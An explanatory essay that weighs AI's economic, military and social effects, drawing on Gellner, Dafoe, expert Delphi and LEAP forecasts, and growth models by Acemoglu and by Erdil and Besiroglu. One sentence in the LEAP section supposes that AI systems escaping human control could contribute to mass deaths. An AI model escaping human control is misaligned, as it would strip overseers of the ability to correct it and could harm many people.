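# Economic, military and social effects of AI: which will matter most, and how to tell

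## What is being compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do tasks for which people normally need intelligence, such as writing, translating, recognising a face or planning a route. AI is expected to change how countries produce wealth, how they fight, and how people think and treat one another. Researchers disagree about which of these changes will be largest, and most forecasts cover only one of them.

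If a historian writing a general history of this century in 2100 had room for only one chapter on AI, would it belong in the part on the economy, on war, or on the mind and social life? People alive now are badly placed to answer. The philosopher and anthropologist Ernest Gellner argued in *Plough, Sword, and Book* (1988) that history's structure is visible only in hindsight. His reviewer in the London Review of Books agreed, writing that people who lived through the Neolithic and industrial revolutions could not have conceived where those revolutions would lead.

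Economic effects are changes in output, productivity (output for a given amount of labour and equipment), prices, wages, employment, and the distribution of income and wealth. A small example today is a firm that lets a chatbot answer most of its customers' questions and hires fewer clerks. Military effects are changes in how states and armed groups fight, deter and coerce, and in the balance of power between them. An example is a drone whose software keeps it on target after jamming has cut the pilot's radio link. Social effects are changes in human psychology, relationships, beliefs and culture, as when a teenager starts taking her troubles to a chatbot instead of a friend.

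The three-way split is older than AI. Gellner sorted human activity into production, coercion and cognition (the plough, the sword and the book of his title), and his last chapter discusses the future of each separately. In the passages reproduced by Heller, in *#37 Gellner’s Fundamental Structure of History*, Gellner declines to assume that any one of the three is crucial, and he adds that a classification is more or less useful, rather than true or false. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) lists earlier definitions of "transformative AI", including one with a similar trio, by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, which refers to radical changes in "welfare, wealth or power". The match with social, economic and military effects is loose, since welfare covers much more than psychology and relationships.

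### Borderline cases

Many uses of AI fall under more than one heading, and a ranking is unreliable if it counts them twice or moves them between headings to suit the argument. A two-part rule is enough to classify most of them. A deliberate act and the direct damage it does go under the heading that fits the act's purpose, while an unintended consequence goes under the heading that fits what it changes.

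A cyberattack can be military or economic. When a state shuts down a neighbour's power grid to force a concession, both the attack and the lost output count as military, just as a bombed factory counts as war damage. When criminals hack a bank to steal money, the attack is economic. If a government hacks the bank to pay for missiles, the theft is economic and the purchase of the missiles is military.

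Propaganda, likewise, is military when a state uses it to break an enemy's will to fight and social when a movement uses it to win converts at home. If a wartime campaign leaves people unable to trust any news for years afterwards, that distrust is a social effect, because the campaign's planners were aiming at something else. Unemployment is the clearest example of the second half of the rule. The lost wage is an economic effect, while the loss of meaning that may follow is social, even though its cause is economic.

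Surveillance is harder to classify because the same equipment moves between uses. E-International Relations describes licence-plate readers that went from Iraq to American streets. It also describes a camera aircraft designed to circle a city all day so that analysts could trace whoever had planted a bomb. Its developer then wanted to sell it for fighting crime. An army that hunts insurgents with such a camera produces a military effect, and an employer who times his warehouse staff produces an economic one. A government that watches its own citizens does not fit well in any category. Gellner's "coercion" would include it, since the term covers rulers' hold over their subjects. But military effects as defined above concern force between states and armed groups, so domestic surveillance falls on the social side, for its effects on trust and on what people dare to say. This is a judgement call,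 and it affects the ranking. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that AI surveillance could permanently change the powers of states, so counting domestic surveillance as military would considerably strengthen the military case.

### Two readings of the question

"Which effect will carry most weight in AI's trajectory?" can mean either how large each effect on the world will be, or how strongly each force (the pursuit of profit, rivalry between states, people's wishes and fears) shapes the development of AI itself. The economist Robert Heilbroner drew much the same distinction in an essay on technology and history. He wrote that if the steam-mill "gives" a society capitalism, then technology is a prime mover of social history, but we still have to ask whether technology's own development follows laws.

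The motives for developing AI can differ from its effects. For example, fear of a rival might drive AI research for thirty years without a war. A historian in 2100 would then find many military motives for the research but hardly any military events that resulted from it.

Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, discussed steering in an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He argued that many groups can ignore a new technology until one group adopts it and gains an advantage. The others must then follow or lose resources to the adopter. He pictures layers of selection, with the natural environment at the top, military and economic competition beneath it, and culture and psychology lower still. The higher layers limit how long a culture can follow its own course.

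His main case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. The arrangement held for roughly 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships and demonstrated his cannon. After about fifteen years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

It is a good case, but Dafoe admits that few are so clear-cut. He also grants that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era. His argument is also limited as a basis for a three-way ranking because he treats military and economic competition as one layer. It supports placing both above culture as forces on technology but doesn't help in choosing between them.

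Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, separate the military side more sharply. They argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, so stronger competition among states speeds adoption. However, they study the adoption of technology that mostly comes from abroad, not what inventors choose to build.

*Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, predicted that the state's control over AI development would grow and researchers' political influence would shrink. All three forces are visible in current American policy. In a conversation published by the Council on Foreign Relations, the interviewer describes what the writer Sebastian Mallaby calls the AI trilemma, in which policymakers want innovation for growth and an advantage over China, but must also guard against a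 national security catastrophe and reassure an anxious public.

The more natural meaning of "matter most" is "have the largest effects". The forces that steer AI influence the size of those effects indirectly, by changing which systems get built and how soon.

### General-purpose technologies and diffusion

Much of the argument about how large AI's effects will be depends on what sort of technology it is. A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Electricity is the usual example, because it came to light homes, carry telephone calls and drive factory machines. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, adds that such a technology often brings a new "method of invention", a way to discover things as well as make them.

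The definition excludes some widely used and important technologies. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, point out that screws are used in a huge range of industries but only to fasten things, so they lack the computer's variety of uses. They exclude aircraft on similar grounds, but concede that the boundary is fuzzy and that some scholars would include them. Nuclear weapons don't meet the definition either, because they transformed war and diplomacy but didn't change most of the economy.

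*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) likens AI more to electricity and the combustion engine than to any specific weapon. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) argues that general-purpose technologies have historically brought broad economic, military and political transformations. If AI belongs to this class, it should have large effects in several areas, but classifying it this way doesn't establish whether the economic effects or others will be largest.

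Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a society after its invention. Ding and Dafoe calculate that Russia took until 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910. Such delays occur partly because buying a new machine is easier than reorganizing production around it. A factory owner who replaced his central steam engine with an electric motor saved very little energy. The large gains came after plants had scrapped their shafts and belts and given each machine its own motor, which required better machine tools and a new layout.

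*Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) finds that steam, electricity and information technology all had big effects on productivity, but only after a lag, which was substantial for steam and electricity. Ding and Dafoe report a delay in the military too, where electrical inventions took many decades to spread across branches. AI may not be as slow. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that it connects to existing information systems, and they think it could match electricity's effect on society in a much shorter time.

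### Four choices behind any ranking

Two people can agree on every fact about AI and still rank its effects differently, because the ranking also depends on which measure, time horizon and baseline they choose, and on how they weigh unlikely disasters.

Which effects matter most depends partly on how importance is measured. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone distinguish the breadth of a change (how many parts of life it touches) from its extremity (how large it is) and from whether anyone could practically reverse it. Electricity's effects were far broader than those of nuclear weapons, but nuclear weapons have the better claim to importance if the measure is change in relations between great powers. Economic comparisons also depend on whether one measures the level of output per hour or its growth rate. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) give the example of the light bulb, which permanently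 raised output per hour but raised its growth rate only until everyone had one, so its effect looks important on the first measure and transient on the second.

Economic effects tend to be the easiest to measure, but that does not mean they are the largest. Statistical offices publish figures on output and wages every quarter. Ding and Dafoe warn that the results of innovation are much harder to measure in armed forces than in the civilian economy. Trust and loneliness are no easier to measure. Analysts can put all three kinds of effect on one scale by converting deaths and wellbeing into money, but the conversion rates are disputed. A measure of size alone also gives the same weight to an equally large boom and slump, so "matters most" does not mean "does most good" or "does most harm".

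The ranking depends on the time horizon. In a 2024 City Journal discussion, the scientist Shivaji Sondhi suggested that economic change might take around 50 years to shape culture, while politics plays out over five to ten. These are conversational guesses with no data behind them, but if they are even roughly right, a ranking for 2035 will miss most of the cultural effect. A longer horizon can also make an effect look smaller. Dafoe says the growth curves of Germany and Japan returned to their pre-war paths within a decade of the Second World War. The war's effect on output would have looked overwhelming in 1946 but is barely visible in the later curve. Because that curve doesn't count the war's deaths, the horizon and the measure have to be chosen together.

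An effect of AI is the difference between the world with AI and the world as it would have been without it. That baseline world would also have changed over time. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with nuclear technology for its risks and with the Industrial Revolution for its power to transform, but also treats it as a continuation of fifty years of computing, from the personal computer to the internet and the mobile phone. If AI does continue that history, ordinary growth forecasts already include some of its contribution, because they extend a trend that earlier computing helped produce. AI might then keep growth at its usual rate when it would otherwise have slowed, which would be a large effect even though growth figures would show no jump. Similarly, if people were already spending fewer evenings with friends before chatbots arrived, only the decline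 beyond that trend is an effect of AI.

The usual way to weigh unlikely disasters against more certain effects is by expected value, which is found by multiplying each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI is certain to cause an economic change worth 100 units and has a 2% chance of causing a war that does 10,000 units of harm. The expected harm from the war is 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 units, so military effects rank first. If the chance of war is 0.5% instead, the expected harm is 50 units and economic effects rank first. Nobody can tell by counting past cases whether the true probability of such a war is 2% or 0.5%.

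Someone who ranks effects by the single most likely outcome would ignore the war in both versions. The physicist Leo Szilard took the opposite approach to a 10% possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. According to slides from the Future of Life Institute (2019), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, he thought the conservative course was to assume that it would happen and take every precaution. That rule is sensible for deciding what to guard against, but it works much less well for ranking effects because it gives a one-in-ten catastrophe the same weight as a certain one.

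## What surveyed experts and forecasters say

Past cases can't settle how likely an AI-assisted war or a lasting collapse in trust is, so researchers ask experts for estimates. The experts usually judge particular risks and outcomes, such as cyberattacks or job losses, rather than economic, military or social effects as a whole. Readers can only infer a ranking of the three from these answers, and the ranking changes with the question asked.

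### Harm over the next five years

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) compared 24 risks using a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey over several rounds, see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and may revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, who had each worked on AI risk for at least two years or made at least three substantial research contributions. Of these, 214 took part in all three rounds.

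Members rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 (environmental harm) to 163 (lack of transparency in AI systems). For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. Catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. Treating the first two as equally severe is disputable. Members answered once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

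Five risks had the highest mean severity:

| Risk | Members claiming expertise | Mean severity, no new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
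| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

Only some of these fit the three headings. Weapons and cyberattacks are mostly military, though the category also includes lone actors who misuse ordinary AI tools. Power centralization is mostly economic, since it concerns who owns powerful AI systems and who benefits from them. False information is social. "Dangerous capabilities" covers skills that an AI system could put to many uses, from persuasion to weapons design. "Competitive dynamics" means the race between developers or states, which is more an influence on how AI develops than an effect of AI.

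The five risks have similar mean severity ratings, but their estimated chances of catastrophe differ more. The chance is higher for the military risk, weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%), than for power centralization (18.0%) or false information (12.8%). These estimates are uncertain, and the 95% intervals for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) and false information (8.9% to 18.1%) overlap.

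The military lead also shrinks when experts assume some safeguards. Weapons and cyberattacks fall to 12%, one point above power centralization. Inequality and unemployment, which were not in the top five for severity, are also at 11%. Only five risks stay above 10%, and the remaining one is environmental harm, so false information must have dropped below that level.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that estimates for the most likely catastrophes may have fallen furthest because experts think these catastrophes are easier to prevent, because work on them is already under way, or simply because the estimates started higher. The data can't separate these explanations. If experts do think weapons are easier to control than inequality, military effects have a clear lead only in a world that does nothing new about AI.

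All 272 panel members also saw the full list of 24 risks and picked up to three that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8% of members, followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (21.6% each). Random picks would have given each risk at most 12.5%, so the top risk got about twice the share expected by chance, though nearly three-quarters of the panel did not pick it.

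This result doesn't clearly put military effects first, because the list had one entry for weapons and several for what people believe. Disinformation and loss of consensus reality (personalised falsehoods that leave people without shared facts) together drew about 44 picks per 100 experts, against 27 for weapons. Some experts will have picked both, and some disinformation would be wartime propaganda, which counts as military. Still, if the two had been a single entry, a social risk might well have ranked first.

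One social risk, overreliance and unsafe use, ranked eighth among the panel's concerns but 20th in severity. It includes emotional dependence on AI systems and weaker ties between people. The gap may be partly because only the 111 members who claimed expertise in overreliance could rate its severity, whereas any member could name it as a concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks may stand out especially to people who work in other fields, or that experts care about things the severity scale doesn't fully capture.

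The scale's contents suggest that it missed some social harms. It describes harm in ten areas, including deaths, damaged infrastructure, financial loss, discrimination, democratic norms and privacy, but none covers loneliness, dependence or lost friendships. An expert who expected chatbots to weaken fifty million friendships would have had no obvious place to record that harm unless it also led to deaths, financial loss or lost rights. Saeri and colleagues concede that experts may find it easier to picture the thresholds for security harms than for gradual social and economic change. The low severity score is therefore weak evidence that overreliance matters little.

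### Disasters up to 2050

Forecasts over a longer period come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. Every month the institute puts new questions to a panel that includes 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. It also surveys 60 superforecasters, people whose forecasts in past tournaments were highly accurate, and about 1,400 members of the American public.

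In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35% (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

Forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate weaponization. This ranking gives less prominence to military causes than the Delphi study's does. A power grid failure caused by faulty AI software involves no use of force, and the lost output is an economic effect. Cyberattacks could be military or economic. Social effects such as increased loneliness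 were unlikely to appear because they don't happen in a single event.

The institute also asked about a global catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years because of AI. If AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans across tasks, the figures are 1% and 10%. A 10% chance of some 800 million deaths would outweigh almost anything else in an expected-value ranking. It would not necessarily count as a military effect, because AI could contribute to that many deaths through a war, a pathogen that a small group releases, or systems that escape human control.

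Rapid progress also raised the panel's forecasts of political and criminal harm. The median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two of eight large democracies, including the United States, India and Germany, will have become authoritarian by 2040. Forecasters had surveillance and censorship in mind, which count as social effects when governments use them at home. Experts expected Americans to report cybercrime losses of $70 billion in 2031 under rapid progress and $46 billion under slow progress. Even the lower figure is more than double the nearly $21 billion reported for 2025.

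For *Global Foresight 2036*, published in February 2026, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists from 72 countries in November and December 2025. Thirty percent named war between major powers as the biggest threat to global prosperity over the next decade, while 14% named job losses and economic disruption from technology such as AI, up from 6% the year before.

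These answers don't show that respondents rank AI's military effects above its economic ones, because they were choosing among threats of every kind. Seventy percent of them expect China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, and someone who expects that could name war as the main threat regardless of AI. The survey has no figure for how much AI changes the likelihood or deadliness of war. The 14% figure is closer to a judgement about AI, but it also covers other technologies.

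### Work, companionship and relationships

In LEAP's first three waves, in 2025, the median expert forecast that generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) will assist 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4.1% in November 2024. The public's median forecast was 10%. The median expert also expected 15% of adults to report in 2030 that they use AI at least once a day for company, emotional support or a simulated relationship, up from a starting figure of 6%. The forecast for 2040 was 30%.

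The 18% and 15% forecasts don't show that the economic and social effects will be about equal, because the first is a share of hours and the second a share of people. An adult who talks to a chatbot for two minutes each evening counts fully towards the 15%. Neither figure measures an effect, either. An assisted hour may produce twice as much as an unassisted one, or no more, and a chatbot may replace an evening with friends or an evening alone. Still, the forecasts suggest that experts expect AI to enter private life on a large scale, as well as offices.

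LEAP also includes many questions about economic outcomes. Its fourth wave, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, included questions about technology companies' valuations and hiring. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts for the American economy as a whole in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

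In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about psychology and relationships, including whether AI will make people better or worse at several things over the next 20 years. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains the clearest negative finding about social effects in any of these surveys: 68.4% of experts expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. 66.7% of the public expect the same, but only 50.9% of superforecasters do.

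Experts are more optimistic about other psychological effects. Most expect people to become better at solving problems (72.7%) and at making difficult decisions (58.3%). Fewer members of the public expect these improvements (48.6% and 36.9%). Because experts expect AI to help with reasoning but hurt relationships, it is hard to add up the social effects, even before comparing them with other kinds of effects.

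In the same wave, 57.5% of experts predicted that AI's overall impact on the United States would be somewhat or very positive. If the same people answered both questions, at least a quarter of them must hold this view while also being among the 68.4% who expect relationships to get worse. Those experts expect benefits elsewhere to outweigh the harm to relationships. This is about as close as the LEAP answers come to weighing one kind of effect against another, and it counts somewhat against putting social harm first. The evidence is limited because the percentages don't measure how much worse experts expect relationships to get, so an expert who foresees a slight decline and one who foresees mass isolation give the same answer.

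### Benefits and overall importance

When experts are asked about AI's benefits, economic effects become more prominent, and longer life emerges as a large effect that fits none of the three headings. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes among the possible gains from rapid progress over a million fewer deaths from diseases that can't currently be eradicated, and a ten-year rise in life expectancy. Greater wealth is clearly an economic effect. Drug companies may produce longer life too, but most of its value to the person who lives longer never appears in output or wages. A ranking that omits longer life will understate AI's benefits, and one that counts it as economic will make the case for economic effects much stronger.

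If people become richer and healthier but not happier, ranking AI's effects by income will give different results from ranking them by how people feel about their lives.

Fifty-six percent of the Atlantic Council's respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on global affairs by 2036, and 32% did not. In the Council's *Global Foresight 2025*, the positive share was 58%, up seven points from the year before. These are the same kind of people who worry most about great-power war, so they evidently don't see AI mainly as a cause of it. But "global affairs" is a broad term, and respondents could have had trade, diplomacy or medicine in mind.

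The broadest measure in LEAP is the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact on society. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology "of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 is one "of the millennium", such as agriculture. Level 10, "of the epoch", is comparable to the rise of humans.

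In summer 2025, LEAP's experts gave on average a 63% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would reach at least level 8, and a 32% chance of at least level 9. In spring 2026 they gave a 70% chance of at least level 8 (35% for level 8, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10). The better comparison uses only people who answered both times. Among them, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed (7.18 to 7.25). The share of experts who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

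That is a real but modest shift, since 74% of respondents stayed within one level of their earlier answer and 11% lowered their forecast by more than one level. It also concerns AI's total impact, not its economic, military or social effects separately. A forecaster can reach level 9 by expecting an economic boom, a transformation of war, or a change in how people live together. The Forecasting Research Institute's comparisons may encourage people to think of civilian life, since they include electricity, cars, credit cards and farming but no weapons. They still don't separate economic from social effects, because electricity changed both factories and how people spent their evenings.

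### How far the panels can be trusted

Saeri and colleagues invited some experts to their Delphi panel and let others nominate themselves, and they acknowledge that the volunteers may be unusually concerned about AI risk. A rough comparison with LEAP supports this suspicion. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050. If one does happen by then, they think there is a one-in-four chance that it will happen by 2031, which implies a chance of about 16% by that year. The Delphi panel gave 21% by September 2030 to weapons and cyberattacks alone, with the same financial threshold but a million deaths instead of 50.

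Different definitions explain some of this gap. The Delphi scale included intangible harms and gradual losses, whereas LEAP's forecasters had to imagine an event. Multiplying two medians also gives only a rough figure. Still, the Delphi probabilities look high, and they are more reliable as a guide to which risks alarm specialists than as estimates of how often catastrophes will occur.

There is no reason to assume that every group of specialists exaggerated its probabilities equally, so exaggeration may have changed the order of the risks. The make-up of the panel could also have affected the list of top concerns, since 112 members claimed expertise in the loss of consensus reality and only 66 claimed it in inequality and unemployment. Nearly four-fifths of the panel came from Europe or North America, so its answers are weak evidence of how people in poorer countries would order these risks.

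The Atlantic Council's sample is more obviously skewed. The Council drew it from its own network of strategists, about half of them American and roughly three-quarters over 50. People who have spent their careers studying war are likely to think of it when asked about threats.

LEAP is broader, and profession seems to matter little within it. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. So the panel's economists are not skewing its results towards economic answers, at least on the questions about AI progress that the institute tested. Individuals disagree far more than professions do. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about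 half of the total variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which is visible in a median.

The wording of one LEAP question about the speed of AI progress also led to misreported results. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to predict the panel's own later verdict, but at first reported the answers as if they were ordinary probabilities. An expert who is sure that a quarter of her colleagues will call the progress "rapid" can answer 25% while thinking that rapid progress is almost impossible. The blogger titotal explained the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute revised its report and *Introducing LEAP*. The mistake makes it harder to say how likely rapid progress is, though it doesn't invalidate forecasts of what would happen if progress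 is rapid, such as the 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100.

No correction can fix vague wording in survey questions. "Meaningful relationships", "positive impact" and "global affairs" mean different things to different people, which may explain some of the gap between experts' and the public's answers.

Most of these forecasts are too recent to check for accuracy, and the early results concern AI's abilities, not its effects. In spring 2026 LEAP asked experts and the public to predict the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled human would need. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, according to METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the public 3 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes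 for a preview of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The record had therefore nearly reached the experts' year-end prediction by May, which suggests that the panel underestimates the speed of technical progress. It may not underestimate economic, military and social effects to the same degree, because people can be slow to adopt a new tool, and a forecaster who was wrong about software tasks may still be right about friendships or wars.

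A different weakness of the Atlantic Council's panel is that its answers can change a lot in a year. The share who expected nobody to use a nuclear weapon over the next decade rose from 52% to 78% between two surveys. That could mean the world became much safer in those twelve months, or that respondents were reacting to the news. The Council's own economists, Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin, also think the panel is "very likely wrong" to expect China to be the leading economic power by 2036. They calculate that at 2025 growth rates China's economy would not pass the US economy until 2041.

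## The case for economic effects first

The argument that AI's economic effects will matter most starts from AI being a general-purpose technology. It is useful in most kinds of work, so it raises what a country can produce with the same people and equipment. Even slightly faster growth compounds into a much larger economy after a few decades. That wealth pays for armies and changes how people live, so a good part of this century's military and social change will result from higher production.

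Karger and colleagues show how an extra percentage point of annual growth compounds. An economy that grows by 2.5% a year doubles in 28 years, and one that grows by 3.5% doubles in 20. At the faster rate, America's gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) would be $54.7 trillion in 2050 instead of $43.7 trillion. That 25% difference is roughly how much the economy has grown since 2016.

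Suppose a government spends 3% of GDP on its armed forces. On the faster path, it could spend about $330 billion more on them in 2050 without raising that share. Households would have more to spend too, and income affects how many hours people work, how long they study and whether they can afford to live alone.

The last step of the argument, from wealth to armies and daily life, shows that economic effects come early in a chain of causes, but an early cause can be smaller than what follows from it. If AI makes a country rich and the country then buys missiles and fires them, the destruction is still a military effect under the classification rule given earlier, and it could outweigh the economic gain.

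### Wealth and the rise of great powers

*The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), the historian Paul Kennedy's study of five centuries of rivalry between states, makes the best-known argument that military power follows productive strength. In long wars, the side with more factories, ships and credit has usually outlasted the other. Military strength can come long after economic strength. The United States had the world's largest economy for decades before it kept a large army in peacetime. Kennedy also described the reverse effect, in which a state that spends too much on distant military commitments invests too little at home and weakens its economy.

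In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding agrees that technology changes the balance of power through the economy, but he explains the process differently. The IMF's review of the book (2024) names Kennedy as a populariser of the "leading sectors" theory, which holds that a country rises by being first to dominate an important new industry. Ding thinks this theory misreads past industrial revolutions. American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, the four industries usually credited with making America the leading economy.

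Ding argues that great powers rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy. The United States did this with machine tools and new manufacturing methods, helped by schools and colleges that trained large numbers of ordinary engineers. Japanese firms came to dominate consumer electronics and semiconductors in the later twentieth century, but in Ding's account the United States stayed ahead because it spread computers through more of its economy. If he is right, a country's power will depend less on owning the best AI model in a given year than on how many of its hospitals, warehouses and tax offices can use AI well.

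There have been only a few industrial revolutions, so any theory of this kind rests on a handful of cases. Kennedy and Ding also write about relative power. AI could make every country twice as rich without changing their ranking, or change the ranking while adding little to world output. Kennedy and Ding give good evidence that economic differences between states have large consequences, but judging how much richer AI will make the world requires economists' models of growth.

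### Acemoglu's calculation

Forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over a decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Daron Acemoglu, a 2024 Nobel laureate in economics, has a forecast near the bottom of that range. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he estimates AI's effect on total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital and the usual measure of technology's contribution to growth.

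His method is a version of Hulten's theorem. The productivity gain for the whole economy equals the affected tasks' share of output multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if AI cut costs by 20% in tasks that make up a tenth of the economy, productivity would rise by 2%.

According to AI Frontiers, Acemoglu estimates that AI will affect only about 5% of output, and that the same people and machines will produce 0.71% more in total after ten years. These figures imply an average cost saving of about 14% on the affected output, since 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.007. The total gain would add roughly 0.07 percentage points to growth each year.

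Acemoglu arrives at such a low share by dividing tasks into easy and hard ones. In an easy task, such as transcribing a recording, the steps are clear and anyone can check the result. In a hard task, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class of teenagers, success depends on context and may not be visible for a long time. He therefore expects AI to imitate average human performance at best in hard tasks. AI can write marketing copy, but copywriters are only 0.17% of American workers, while health care alone employs about 13%. People who lose easy work move into hard work, where AI contributes little.

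The multiplication is reasonable for small changes, and most critics object to the numbers that go into it. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out its effect on research, which may be the largest part. It says productivity growth could double if more fields of science could make progress by using more computing power. This is a fair objection to using his figure for 2050 or 2100, but a weaker one to a ten-year forecast, because discoveries often take years to become products.

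Other economists get larger results even when they focus on individual tasks. Karger and colleagues' literature review includes an estimate by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, which is 7 to 18 times Acemoglu's. That estimate depends heavily on how many tasks firms can automate profitably. The economist Anton Korinek rejects the division into easy and hard tasks. He sees difficulty as a continuous scale and expects AI to keep moving up it, which would soon make any fixed split out of date. AI systems have passed medical licensing and bar exams, which is some evidence for his view, though success on an exam is easier to check than success in treating a patient.

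Even a productivity gain as small as Acemoglu estimates could come with large economic effects, because these include changes in who gets the income, which total output doesn't measure. He thinks the most likely outcome is higher productivity with a smaller share of income going to workers. Something similar happened in early industrial Britain, where output per worker rose while real wages stagnated until about the mid-nineteenth century. Kishtainy describes hand-loom weavers in Manchester who lost their trade to machines and survived on collapsing wages by working 18 hours a day.

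### Automated labour and explosive growth

Korinek's scenarios reach growth of 18% a year, which is about 250 times Acemoglu's estimate when both are expressed as annual rates. AI Frontiers puts the ratio at 25 because it divides Korinek's annual rate by Acemoglu's ten-year total.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider even faster growth in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. At that rate, output would double in under three years.

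The argument starts from the fact that ordinary growth is limited by the supply of workers. A firm can buy more machines whenever it has the money, but a country can't manufacture more workers. A machinist with ten lathes does not produce ten times as much as a machinist with one, so extra machines bring smaller and smaller gains. If AI could do whatever a human worker does, this limit would disappear. Firms could spend part of each year's output on more AI workers, which would raise the next year's output and help pay for still more.

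Research strengthens the loop. In a simple version of the model, output is Y = A × K^β, where A is the level of technology, K is the stock of machines (now including AI workers) and β is the percentage by which output rises when K rises by 1%. New ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Using American data, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that 1% more research effort eventually yields only about 0.32% more technology. Growth still accelerates if 0.32 + β is greater than 1, because increasing both machines and research effort by 1% then eventually raises output by more than 1%. That requires β to be above 0.68. Many economists would put it close to 1, reasoning that a second copy of every factory and worker should produce about as much as the first.

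Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could exceed 30% without any new technology if AI workers were cheap enough. An AI system that can replace one worker would have to cost less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They estimate that such a system would cost about $15,000, based on 2023 hardware prices and a guess that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At that cost, the economy would need to invest about 20% of its output, which is normal for a rich country.

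That result depends heavily on the guess about how fast the brain computes. If it performs 10^16 operations a second, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Erdil and Besiroglu think falling prices would solve this, since the cost of computing halves about every two and a half years. A tenfold fall would take a little over eight years at that pace. But their figure leaves out the robots AI would need for physical work, and the rise in chip prices that a rush to build hundreds of millions of AI workers might cause.

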